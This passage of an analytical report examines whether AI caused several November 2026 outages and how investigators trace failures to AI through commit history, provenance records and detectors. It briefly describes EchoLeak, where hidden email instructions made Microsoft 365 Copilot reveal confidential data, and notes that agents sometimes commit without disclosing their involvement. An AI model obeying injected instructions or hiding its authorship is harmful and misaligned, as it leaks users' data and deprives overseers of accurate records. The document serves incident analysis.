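The two explanations may describe the same events. Mint calls the July fault a "scalability" defect, so the fix could have been part of work to help the gateway handle more traffic. The "recent network change" could be the move of Teams traffic to the shared gateway. Alternatively, the first statement may have been partly wrong, since Microsoft issued it while still restoring service.

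The final report, dated 20 November, changed some details again. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* covers the preliminary version, in which an unrelated issue from the previous day had taken the 14 percent of capacity offline. In the final version, those servers were offline for a routine software update. Microsoft also added peak demand as a fourth factor and specified that the 80 percent referred to servers in North America.

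Explanations of complicated failures often improve as engineers study them, so these changes don't suggest that Microsoft was hiding something. But Microsoft had denied AI's involvement in its first statement, a week before it finished its review. It may already have known which code was at fault, since engineers had begun to reverse the change by 07:20 that day. If Microsoft labels code that AI helped to write, it could have checked that code within minutes, but without such labels the check might have been impossible.

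### What "not related to cyber or AI / agents" covers

Microsoft's denial could mean at least four things, each of which would rule out one of AI's possible roles.

| Possible meaning | Role ruled out | What the published accounts establish |
|---|---|---|
| No agent changed the live system | Actor | Microsoft denied this directly, and routine automation moved the traffic |
| No one followed AI advice | Adviser | Microsoft's later wording may cover this, and no reported step depended on advice |
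| No AI wrote or reviewed the July fix | Author | Microsoft has not specifically addressed this |
| No AI-driven work prompted the fix | Finder | Microsoft has not addressed this, though the slow rollout is weak evidence against an urgent security repair |

Read literally, the denial covers all four. For example, if a model had written the faulty fix, the outage would clearly be "related to" AI. But "AI / agents" could mean AI of any kind or only AI agents. Someone who is asked during an outage whether AI was responsible might well think only of an agent that had just broken something.

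Microsoft's later statements do not settle whether AI wrote the fix. After the preliminary report, the company confirmed that the outage was not an incident involving AI agents, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. That denial is narrower than the first. Accounts of the final report use broader terms. IBTimes UK relays that "AI tooling" did not cause the outage, and El Cronista that Microsoft ruled out "the use of AI tools". A coding assistant is an AI tool, so Microsoft may be denying that AI wrote the fix. It could equally mean that nobody was using AI tools on the gateway when it failed.

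The denial is most convincing for the actor role. The failure needed no decision by an agent, since the traffic moved automatically and the defect was already in place. The adviser role seems unlikely for the same reason. However, the published accounts don't explain what caused the routing problem in US East or the "separate issue" that made the barriers fail. An agent or bad advice could have contributed to either, although nothing suggests this.

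It is harder to tell whether AI found the problem that the July fix addressed, because press accounts of Microsoft's reports don't identify the problem or explain how it was found. This matters because Senator Warner blamed the November failures on a rush to repair flaws that AI had found. But the July fix took several weeks to reach all the gateway servers. Henderson complained in a memo that a different, urgent fix had taken five to six days to deploy worldwide, so a rollout lasting weeks does not look like an emergency.

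The main uncertainty is who wrote the fix. In the passage that ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes, Lamanna wrote that it "was prepared specifically" for the gateway servers but did not say by whom. According to USBE Online (2026), someone publicly replied to his post to ask whether AI might have introduced the defect in July. No answer from Microsoft has appeared in coverage of the outage or in accounts of the company's final report.

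Some commentators have assumed they know whether AI-written code caused the outage. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) attributes it to code that people had written and reviewed "the old way" and writes that Microsoft explicitly ruled out AI-written code as a cause. Microsoft's known statements don't establish either claim. Their exact wording matters, as it did in Amazon's statements about its March outages.

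Still, the denial is some evidence that AI did not write the fix. Many people at Microsoft could look up the fix's history, and the company would risk serious embarrassment if one of them revealed that the denial was false. The denial would be much stronger evidence if Microsoft had said it had checked. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so it had a reason not to raise the question itself.

If a model did write the fix, the outage would nearly meet all five conditions for a major incident caused by internal AI use. Microsoft was working on its own systems, the fix went through its usual tests and staged release, and the harm was clearly major. It would still need to be shown that the model was a released frontier model and that a competent engineer would have avoided the defect.

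### Why people suspected AI

One reason to suspect AI was that Microsoft's chief executive had said in 2025 that it was writing up to 30 percent of the company's code. The share may have risen by the time the July fix appeared more than a year later. But the figure is an estimate for the whole company, and AI's share could be much lower in a sensitive part of Windows than in a new website. The figure makes it plausible that AI wrote some of the fix, but it can't show whether it did.

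A broader suspicion concerns "comprehension debt", which builds up when a team adds code faster than its members can understand it. Hindustan Times applied the idea to the outage on 13 November, before Microsoft published its preliminary report. Woodruff describes a team of eight with a fixed number of hours for review. If AI lets each member produce three times as much code, either review takes all their time or they start approving changes they haven't properly read.

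Comprehension debt could have contributed to the outage. Reviewers might have missed the defect because they did not understand the fix, and engineers might have been slow to find the defect for the same reason.

There is little evidence that a reviewer who fully understood the code would have caught the problem. Lock contention depends on the amount of traffic and the hardware, neither of which a reviewer can see in the code. Such a reviewer might have noticed that many tasks would share one lock, but could easily have concluded that the wait would be too short to matter, as it was for more than three months.

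The slow diagnosis fits the idea somewhat better. Amanda Silver, another Microsoft executive, called the response a "fog of war" in a memo. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats and struggled to keep track of which explanations they had considered. But Silver blamed diagnostic data scattered across several internal systems, which would have slowed engineers down even if they had understood the code perfectly. It is also hard to connect a sudden failure with a change made months earlier, whoever wrote the change. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data about the health of its systems, so its managers evidently don't regard AI as the main problem.

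### Technical debt and lost knowledge

In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, Hanna and Muldowney offer a rival explanation for the November outages. They blame technical debt, the problems that build up when design and coding decisions favour speed over quality. Companies that expect AI to make engineers more productive, they argue, cut staff and push the remaining employees to release more. Engineers who know the older systems leave, and too few people remain to maintain those systems. The systems can then break even if no AI-written code has been added.

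Some of Microsoft's internal comments support the part about technical debt. According to Silver's memo, Lamanna said in a review that the component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Engineers had apparently tolerated smaller problems in it since long before coding agents existed. Exchange Online also had no second gateway to switch to, and the automated recovery process wasn't designed for such a broad failure. Microsoft's planned repairs address these older weaknesses. They include smaller failure zones, a gateway divided into more separate parts and a different response when Teams has trouble, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

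Technical debt explains the outage's size and length better than its origin. The defect came from a recent fix and was worse on newer machines. Neglect of an old system might have made the fix necessary, but the published accounts don't establish that.

The claim about lost knowledge has less support. Hanna and Muldowney give no evidence that engineers who knew the gateway had left Microsoft. Their main example is a case study of the New York Times, whose management, they write, wanted to release products quickly at the expense of review, testing and documentation. Henderson told staff that he had reviewed the "organizational and structural issues" behind the failures. Those could include staffing, but the reported excerpts don't specify them.

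In their argument, AI also plays a less direct part than in any of the four roles. If Microsoft had neglected maintenance because it expected AI to make up for a smaller workforce, that expectation would have contributed to the outage. This could be an important effect of AI on reliability, but it would not make the outage an incident caused by internal AI use.

Hanna and Muldowney accept that AI-written code may have been involved and think the public is unlikely ever to find out. They argue that companies want to protect their investments in AI and avoid rehiring the people they laid off. They also doubt that private companies will publish postmortems. Microsoft had released its final report to customers eleven days before their article appeared, but so far they have been right that the public would not learn what role AI played, if any.

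### What the testing gap explains

The difference between Microsoft's labs and its live servers is enough to explain why testing missed the defect. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft as blaming "the traffic mix and SKUs used in our labs" (SKUs here are server types). Tests in those labs would probably have missed the defect whether an engineer or an AI model had written it. CrowdStrike's tests missed a latent defect in 2024 for a similar reason.

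Releasing the fix gradually didn't help either. A staged release works well when a change fails soon after it reaches the first machines. This defect appeared only under an unusual combination of extra traffic and missing capacity, which did not occur until long after the last servers had received the fix.

Microsoft had a comparable failure in September 2020, years before companies gave coding agents access to their systems. A latent defect in Microsoft's system for releasing changes safely sent an update meant only for an internal test group straight to live servers. Many customers couldn't sign in, and the automated rollback also failed, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. A hidden defect, a failed safeguard and a failed rollback therefore don't indicate that AI was involved.

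The testing gap doesn't explain why the fix contained the defect. An AI model may have written the fix, but engineers have long made this type of mistake, and the author had no warning from Microsoft's tests. Even if the fix's history showed that a model wrote it, an engineer might have made the same mistake.

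## The bank, NSA and air traffic outages of November 2026

On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions. The next day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, lost its classified internal network. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress in private that AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to repair them. There is good evidence that a security repair caused the NSA outage, but very little that one caused the bank's. A badly installed router caused the failure that grounded flights across the United States on 13 November.

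### From a flaw to a broken system

In October 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The patches, which are changes to the program that remove the flaws, show where AI and people each act.

AI mainly helped to discover the PHP flaws. Calif, the startup that also helped find the Java bug, found them first and had built working attacks by early August, using both frontier models and its own expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. Experts had known of some of the underlying weaknesses since 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz said no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Wiz found the flaws independently,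 with help from Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). It claims that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a top team months.

Google owns Wiz, and Calif was working in an OpenAI programme, so both had reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. But it would be surprising for several teams to solve a problem within the same few months, after experts had set it aside for two years, without some new help.

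PHP's maintainers developed and released the fixes, while OpenAI, Wiz and other companies helped with research and testing, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Wiz used AI to test patches, but nobody has reported that a model wrote the final patches.

People also decided how quickly to act, though AI affected that decision because attackers can use similar models. On 21 October, the day the fixes came out, US agencies told organisations to install them immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after disclosure. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, so the discovery led to some deliberate outages before any patch went wrong.

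The last step, installing the patch, can cause damage. Another program may depend on the behaviour that the patch changes, or a machine may fail to restart. Engineers normally test for such problems, but Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. An organisation could also let an agent install patches, in which case AI would be changing systems as well as finding their flaws. Nobody has reported that the NSA or JPMorgan did this.

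Outside researchers found the PHP flaws, so installing the fixes did not by itself count as internal use of AI. But many banks also search their own systems for flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that in April the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos. If a bank uses a model to find a flaw and the repair brings down the bank's systems, the outage counts as a result of internal use, with AI as the finder.

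### What Congress reportedly heard

The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with the private briefings, reported that banks and agencies were using AI models to check their own systems, and that the resulting fixes temporarily overwhelmed those systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the Sun's report but notes that Stanciuc's outlet had not verified it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team separately told Forlini that botched patching was linked to the NSA outage and "banking outages".

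This evidence is second-hand. Engineers presumably told executives what had failed, executives told lawmakers, and someone who knew about those conversations told a reporter. Along the way, a claim that patching had made outages more likely could easily have become a claim that patches had caused particular outages. The published accounts don't identify the patch that failed at any bank. Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his staff may have heard the same briefings as the Sun's sources. If so, his office's statement adds little independent confirmation.

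The banks also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a flood of AI-found flaws is less embarrassing than careless testing. But a bank that only wanted an excuse would probably have used it in public too, and misleading lawmakers would have been risky.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House hearing on 18 November that there was "no indication that these events are related", according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. His statement does not rule out the patching explanation. Several organisations could each break a different system with a different patch. Their outages would have no technical connection, even though the same pressure to repair flaws contributed to all of them.

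### The NSA's failed restart

The NSA attributed its outage to "scheduled routine maintenance" in a statement that Cox Media Group's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) reproduces. The same day, Clayton told Fox Business that patching after the PHP discovery had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected", and that this had happened at the NSA, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Multiple unnamed sources also told CBS News that PHP patching was involved.

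An agency can install an urgent patch during scheduled maintenance, so both statements may be true. Clayton spoke on the record about an agency he oversees and identified the patch and how it failed. No other November outage has such strong evidence for the patching explanation.

The claim that the NSA rushed its repair is less certain. Clayton dated the PHP update to about ten days before the outage, but the fixes came out almost four weeks before the outage. He may have misremembered or meant a later update, since PHP was preparing to fix a related flaw in its next regular release. If he meant the October fixes, the NSA was still installing them nearly a month after it joined other agencies in telling everyone to patch immediately. The NSA may have repaired machines exposed to the internet first and left its firewalled classified network until later.

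Another source told the New York Times that the network had been unstable for weeks, according to Cox Media Group. Several weeks of patching could explain this, but so could older faults that any restart might have exposed. If older faults were the cause, the PHP flaws may have affected only when the outage happened. If the patch itself or the pace of the work was the problem, AI probably passes the but-for test for its role in finding the flaws, because people had known about some of the weaknesses since 2024 without treating them as urgent.

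Even then, this wouldn't be a major incident caused by internal AI use, because outsiders found the flaws and the harm seems limited, though secrecy makes the harm hard to judge. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* reports that the agency told most staff to stay away from its campus but said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. Sources told CBS News the next day that the network was running again.

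### JPMorgan's "software bug"

The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* quotes a statement in which JPMorgan blamed the outage on "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning computers at its own sites. Some customers couldn't use their cards at cash machines or complete transactions at branches. The bank said that evening that transactions were posting normally. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official cited by Fox Business traced the problem to a software release JPMorgan had rolled out earlier that day.

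Neither JPMorgan nor the FBI official has said what that release was for. It might have been a security patch, but banks also release software to add features, correct errors and comply with new rules. JPMorgan's statement doesn't rule out a security patch, because a defect in a hastily tested patch would also be a software bug.

The public record supports only one bank outage that week, at JPMorgan, with effects on other banks' customers. Forlini also lists outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo, but Bank of America and Citigroup reported no service interruptions, according to RTTNews' *JPMorgan Glitch Disrupts Transactions* (2026). US Bank and PNC said the problem had not directly affected them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*. JPMorgan said other banks' transactions might have been slow, but only when they involved JPMorgan, which would explain many of their customers'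 complaints.

No bank appears to have published a postmortem or publicly blamed a security patch. The role of patches was still an open question in early December, when financial regulators testified to a House committee. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed was working closely with the financial sector on how it uses AI to find and patch flaws, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. Coverage of the hearing includes no finding about JPMorgan's outage.

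If JPMorgan was installing a patch for a flaw found by an AI model it was using, its outage would be a better candidate than the NSA's for a major incident resulting from internal AI use, because the bank serves more than 86 million customers and the disruption lasted for hours. Establishing this would require internal records showing what the release contained, how the bank learned of the flaw and which model it used.

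### What the patch figures can show

The amount of repair work has grown. Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws that Mythos exposed, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites.

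Neither figure measures how often patches break systems. Microsoft combines many fixes in one monthly update, so a company might restart each machine once whether the update repairs 170 flaws or 1,400. A larger update is more likely to break something, but it won't necessarily cause eight times as many outages. Bank of America's hiring shows how much work the bank expected, and with thousands of people on the task, it may also be able to test patches more carefully.

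More patches should still mean more failures overall, but that is little help in identifying the cause of any one failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank makes 2,000 ordinary changes and installs 100 security patches a month, and that each change or patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. Patches would then cause about 5 percent of these outages. If the bank had to install 800 patches a month, their share would rise to about 29 percent, so an ordinary change would still be the more likely cause of a given outage. If hurried testing also tripled the risk of each patch, the share would be about 55 percent. Banks don't publish the figures needed to calculate the actual share.

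The timing is also inconclusive. A general rise in patching should cause extra outages over many months, not a cluster in one week. One widely used patch could cause a cluster, but the PHP fixes had been available for more than three weeks before the first November outage. Nobody has shown that they were involved at JPMorgan or Microsoft.

### The router in Arkansas

Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said on 14 November, the day after the ground stop, that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment, according to IBTimes UK, so his statement could only mean that they had found no sign of AI so far. Later findings are much stronger evidence that AI was not involved.

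The contractor L3Harris was replacing a copper telecommunications line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install a new router there on 21 October. When the technician tried again on 13 November, the router would not configure properly because the fibre line had a fault he didn't know about. He "forced it through", in Bedford's words, and messages from a backup copper line flooded the network, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

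Older equipment became unstable as it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, and the FAA stopped departures for more than four hours. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

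The parties disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between the old and new routers. Cisco, which made the old ones, concluded in a postmortem that L3Harris had put new routers with a certain broadcasting feature in the wrong parts of the network and had been slow to detect the instability, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new routers, says they worked as the installer had configured them. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error" and asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA's root-cause analysis is still preliminary.

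None of these competing explanations involves AI. A person installed the router, and Duffy said the copper line needed replacing because it was due to be discontinued. The first attempt fell on the day the PHP fixes came out, but the router was not a repair for a flaw that AI had found. The technician could have consulted an AI tool, but nobody has suggested he did, and the fault in the fibre line is enough to explain his difficulty.

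The network had also failed in a similar way in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic. An FAA report found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had not worked. Before the 2026 outage, technicians had installed the same type of new router at least 68 times without trouble. Bedford said the failure had exposed "a dormant vulnerability" (a latent defect) in the network's design.

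### Whether "AI caused it" is a fair description

*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) explains the patching account under a headline that attributes "the massive outages" to AI. The article includes the ground stop among those outages, although the patching account doesn't apply to it. The headline also misleads readers about the NSA, because many will imagine that an AI system broke the network. It would be more accurate to say that researchers used AI to find a real flaw and that the repair went wrong.

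Experts disagree about how much blame belongs to the tools. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, called the outages a "failure of implementation". He told Forlini that AI may find a flaw without knowing what else the repair will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. If so, the way the tool presents its findings may contribute to the failure. Steinhauer regards the disruption as a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is inconvenient but better than letting it collapse.

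AI's share of the responsibility also depends on whether attackers would have had it too. If nobody had had capable models, the PHP flaws might have remained too hard to exploit for years, and nobody would have needed to hurry. If only the defenders had gone without AI, attackers might have found the flaws first. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempted attacks about four days before disclosure, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Those attackers may have found the flaws themselves or learned of them from a leak, since many organisations had been preparing for the disclosure.

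Leaving the flaws in place would probably have been worse than the outages that patching caused. Attackers could have stolen passwords and other data from millions of servers, whereas the NSA's network was running again by the next day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed within a week that attackers were exploiting both flaws. It is less clear how much damage patching prevented. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attacks by 24 October, according to The Vanguard USA, although break-ins often become known only weeks or months later.

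AI can be a cause of the NSA's failure under the but-for test even if finding the flaws did far more good than harm. The benefit of patching also doesn't justify every way of installing a patch. A public web server under attack may need the fix within hours, so its owner may reasonably accept some risk of breaking the server. On a firewalled internal network, engineers could probably have taken a few more days to patch a small group of machines first and check that they restarted.

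## How a single failure is traced to AI

Tracing a failure to AI takes four steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Find the change that introduced the fault.
2. Establish who or what produced that change.
3. Establish what the person or agent relied on.
4. Ask what would have happened otherwise.

The disputed cases of 2025 and 2026 stalled at different steps: JPMorgan's outage at the first, Microsoft's at the second, the bad advice at Amazon's store at the third, and Kiro's deletion at AWS at the fourth.

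### Finding the faulty change

Tracing a failure to AI is easy when the damage follows immediately from a command, as it did at PocketOS. It is harder when a defect in code goes unnoticed until it causes a failure. Programmers usually store code in Git, which keeps its history as a series of commits. Each commit records which lines changed, when, and under whose name. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

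The SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller introduced in 2005, uses a project's commit history to trace a bug to its origin. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the algorithm starts from the commit that fixed the bug and finds the earlier commits that last touched the lines the fix removed or changed. It then discards any that cannot be responsible, such as those made after someone had reported the bug.

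Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges customers who spend exactly £50. In June, an engineer fixes this by changing `total > 50` to `total >= 50`. Running `git blame` on the version just before the fix shows that commit `a41c` last changed that line, in March, so SZZ identifies `a41c` as the origin of the bug. An investigator opens that commit and sees that it replaced `>=` with `>`, which confirms the result. If `a41c` had only changed the spacing, the investigator would have to run `git blame` again on the version before that commit.

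The SZZ algorithm is often wrong about which commit introduced a bug. Since 2013, Linux kernel developers have labelled many of their fixes with the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu, Kang and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 of these pairs. Precision (the share of the named commits that were right) and recall (the share of true origins that the algorithm found) were both between 0.40 and 0.60. About 17 percent of the fixes removed no lines, so there was nothing to run `git blame` on. A fix that adds a missing check, like the one CrowdStrike's program lacked, can also remove no lines. More than 13 percent of the bug-introducing commits had no file in common with the fix.

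Language models have improved the method. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a model tools for searching a project's history and instructed it to check whether the bug would exist without a given commit. On 1,500 Linux fixes, it reached a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.711, against 0.452 and 0.578 for the original algorithm, but it still missed more than a quarter of the origins. In one case, `git blame` led to a commit that had only reorganised code, and the model went on to find the origin in a different file, in a commit four years older than the fix. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) notes that some bugs have no single origin because they arise from changes across several commits.

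If an AI agent reformats a whole file, `git blame` will attribute every reformatted line to the agent's commit, including faults that people wrote years earlier. If a person reformats an agent's code, `git blame` will show the person's commit instead of the agent's. Investigators therefore need to read the commit that `git blame` shows and check that it changed how the program behaves.

Engineers can sometimes identify the faulty change without any of these tools, as Microsoft's did when they traced its email outage to the July fix. It is still unclear who or what produced that fix.

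### Provenance records

A commit shows which account submitted it, but *AgenTag* (2026) calls that account an unreliable indicator of whether a person or an agent wrote the change. Investigators need provenance records, the stored evidence of who or what produced the change.

The simplest record of an AI's involvement is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Some agents instead commit under their own accounts. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes both practices and notes that agents may also commit for a developer without disclosing their involvement.

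Prompts and session logs show much more than a commit trailer does. For *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) kept the transcripts of all 25 sessions in which Claude models wrote a 21,000-line program, and built tools that trace a piece of code to the instruction or discovery that led to it. The transcripts showed that 14.3 percent of the times Claude generated code, the code contained an error that tests caught before it was committed. Those errors do not appear in the commit history.

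Agents can also have their own login details for the systems they work on. If PocketOS's agent had used a token issued only to it, Railway's records would have shown that an agent deleted the data.

### Why the records go missing

Even when AI writes all of a project's code, most commits may appear to come from people. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the code for a computer-checked mathematical proof, but only 28.4 percent of the project's 2,778 commits carried an agent's name or trailer. The other 1,990 appeared under people's accounts, partly because agents running on the researchers' computers at first used those accounts.

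An engineer who copies code from a chatbot leaves no trailer, because Git records only that the engineer saved it. Developers can also turn trailers off or remove them. The Linux kernel's rules call for an "Assisted-by" line that names the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed dropping the model's name, arguing that it gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. According to the discussion, at least one maintainer removes the whole line before accepting code. Without the model's name, investigators can't check whether the code came from a frontier model.

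The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line and makes the human submitter fully responsible for the code. An investigator can therefore use the line to find out who is responsible for a change, but not who wrote it.

A commit's co-author trailer can also credit AI wrongly. In April 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by default, even for people who had disabled its AI features, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. TechRadar reported that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Commits from those weeks may therefore credit Copilot with code that a person wrote alone.

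Even an accurate commit trailer on the original contribution doesn't show whether the agent or a later editor wrote the faulty line. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1 percent of the accepted contributions from Claude Code underwent further changes.

Logs may be gone by the time a latent defect is discovered. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Microsoft's defect lay dormant for more than three months, and CrowdStrike's for about five. A company can keep its own copies for longer, but it has to decide to before it knows which change will fail.

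### How well detectors recognise AI-written code

If the records are missing, an investigator might try software that guesses whether AI wrote a piece of code. Horikawa and colleagues tested this approach on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source projects, after removing the agents' names and trailers. Their best detector gave a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 86 percent of the time.

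Only 5.9 percent of the commits in the test came from agents, so most of the commits the detector flags would be human ones. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 would be the work of agents. The detector would flag about 88 commits, but only 29 of those would be from agents, and it would miss the other 30 agent commits. These figures are uncertain, because some of the supposedly human commits may have come from agents that left no trailer.

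A flagged commit is more likely to be an agent's at a company that uses agents heavily. The test results imply that a flag multiplies the odds that an agent wrote the commit by about eight. If agents wrote half of a company's commits, a flagged commit would have about an 89 percent chance of being an agent's, and an unflagged one would still have about a 35 percent chance. These figures hold only if the detector works as well on private code as on the open-source projects, which nobody has shown.

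The detectors also rely more on the commit message than on the code. In a typical project, a message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size and gave the detector only the code, its score for Claude Code fell to 53 percent, barely better than guessing. A person who pastes in AI-written code and writes their own short message would remove the most useful clue.

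Detectors also perform poorly on agents they weren't trained on. The best detector overall, when trained without examples from Claude Code, rated Claude Code's commits as more likely to be AI-written than human ones only 52 percent of the time. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much higher accuracy score of 97.2 percent, but for the easier task of identifying which of five known agents submitted a contribution. An investigator usually has to establish first whether an agent was involved at all.

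Editing makes detection harder still. *Droid* (2025) found that most existing detectors struggled with code that a model had refined, and were almost unusable on AI-written code altered to look human. Much company code now has both human and AI authors, so a given commit may not fit either category. A detector can help investigators choose which commits to examine first, but it can't replace a record made when the code was written.

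### What the person or agent relied on

AI involvement in a change doesn't show that AI influenced the outcome. If an AI tool gave advice, investigators need to know what the engineer read and when. An engineer who asked a chatbot only after deciding what to do may not have relied on the answer. If an agent made the change, investigators need to know what instructions and tool results it received, what documents it read, and when.

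Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into system factors, such as a model's training or the software around it; contextual factors, such as unclear instructions or bad information; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading something. All three could apply to the case of Amazon's outdated wiki, and each would need a different fix. The wiki page was a contextual factor. If the AI tool drew a conclusion the page did not support, that was a cognitive error, and if the tool could not show engineers how old its sources were, that was a system factor.

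To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have:

- activity logs, including prompts, outside information, the model's written reasoning and its actions;
- documentation of the system, the exact model version and its settings, and access to the model if they need to re-run the incident;
- details of the tools the agent used, including its permissions and any errors they returned.

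Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for more than public information with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised that they weren't from the user and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might help, although Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

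In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) would add records of the organisation's decisions, such as approvals, changes to safeguards and risks that managers accepted. At Meta, for example, these might show whether anyone had decided that agents could post on the forum without approval. Sidhu and colleagues also caution that investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened from the systems agents use to store memories.

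Accuracy also varied with the type of advice. In Leith's project, Claude was accurate 94.3 percent of the time when reporting or checking a fact, 89.3 percent when diagnosing the root cause of a problem and 79.4 percent when proposing a design fix. These rates come from a single project, but they suggest that adopting a proposed fix unchecked is riskier than relying on a reported fact.

### Two but-for questions

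To consider what would have happened without AI, investigators can ask whether a careful human would have done the same thing, or whether the engineer involved would have done it that day without the tool. These questions can have opposite answers.

Suppose a parcel company has a database table that looks abandoned. A team has meant to delete it for two years but hasn't found the time. An engineer gives the job to a coding agent, which finds that no program has read the table in the past 30 days and deletes it. But a billing program that reads the table once a quarter fails at its next run, and customers can't book deliveries for a day.

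To answer the careful-human question, the company gives the same task to ten experienced engineers who haven't heard about the outage. Eight of them run the same 30-day check and delete the table, so a careful human would probably have done the same as the agent. But the answer to the same-day question is no, because without the agent, the engineer would have left the table alone on Tuesday, as the team had for two years. By that standard, AI was a cause, although it may only have brought forward a mistake that someone would eventually have made by hand.

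The answers can also be reversed. Suppose the agent deleted the table without checking anything, but the engineer had already typed the same command and was about to run it. The agent did something a careful human would not have done, but the table would have been deleted anyway.

The careful-human question is better for deciding whether to trust an agent with a task, but it overlooks how AI tools lead people to make changes they would otherwise have postponed or never attempted. The same-day question covers failures from those changes, but it would equally cover a failure that happened because the company had hired another engineer. A thorough finding should answer both questions.

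To judge whether a careful human would have made the same mistake, investigators can give the task to engineers who don't know the outcome, since hindsight makes almost any mistake look avoidable. They can also run the agent many times to see how often it repeats the error, if they still have access to the same model version. Whether the failure would have happened that day without AI depends on what the engineer had planned. The best evidence of this is to-do lists, draft commands and messages from before the AI session. The engineer's later recollection is weaker evidence, because by then everyone knows who might be blamed.

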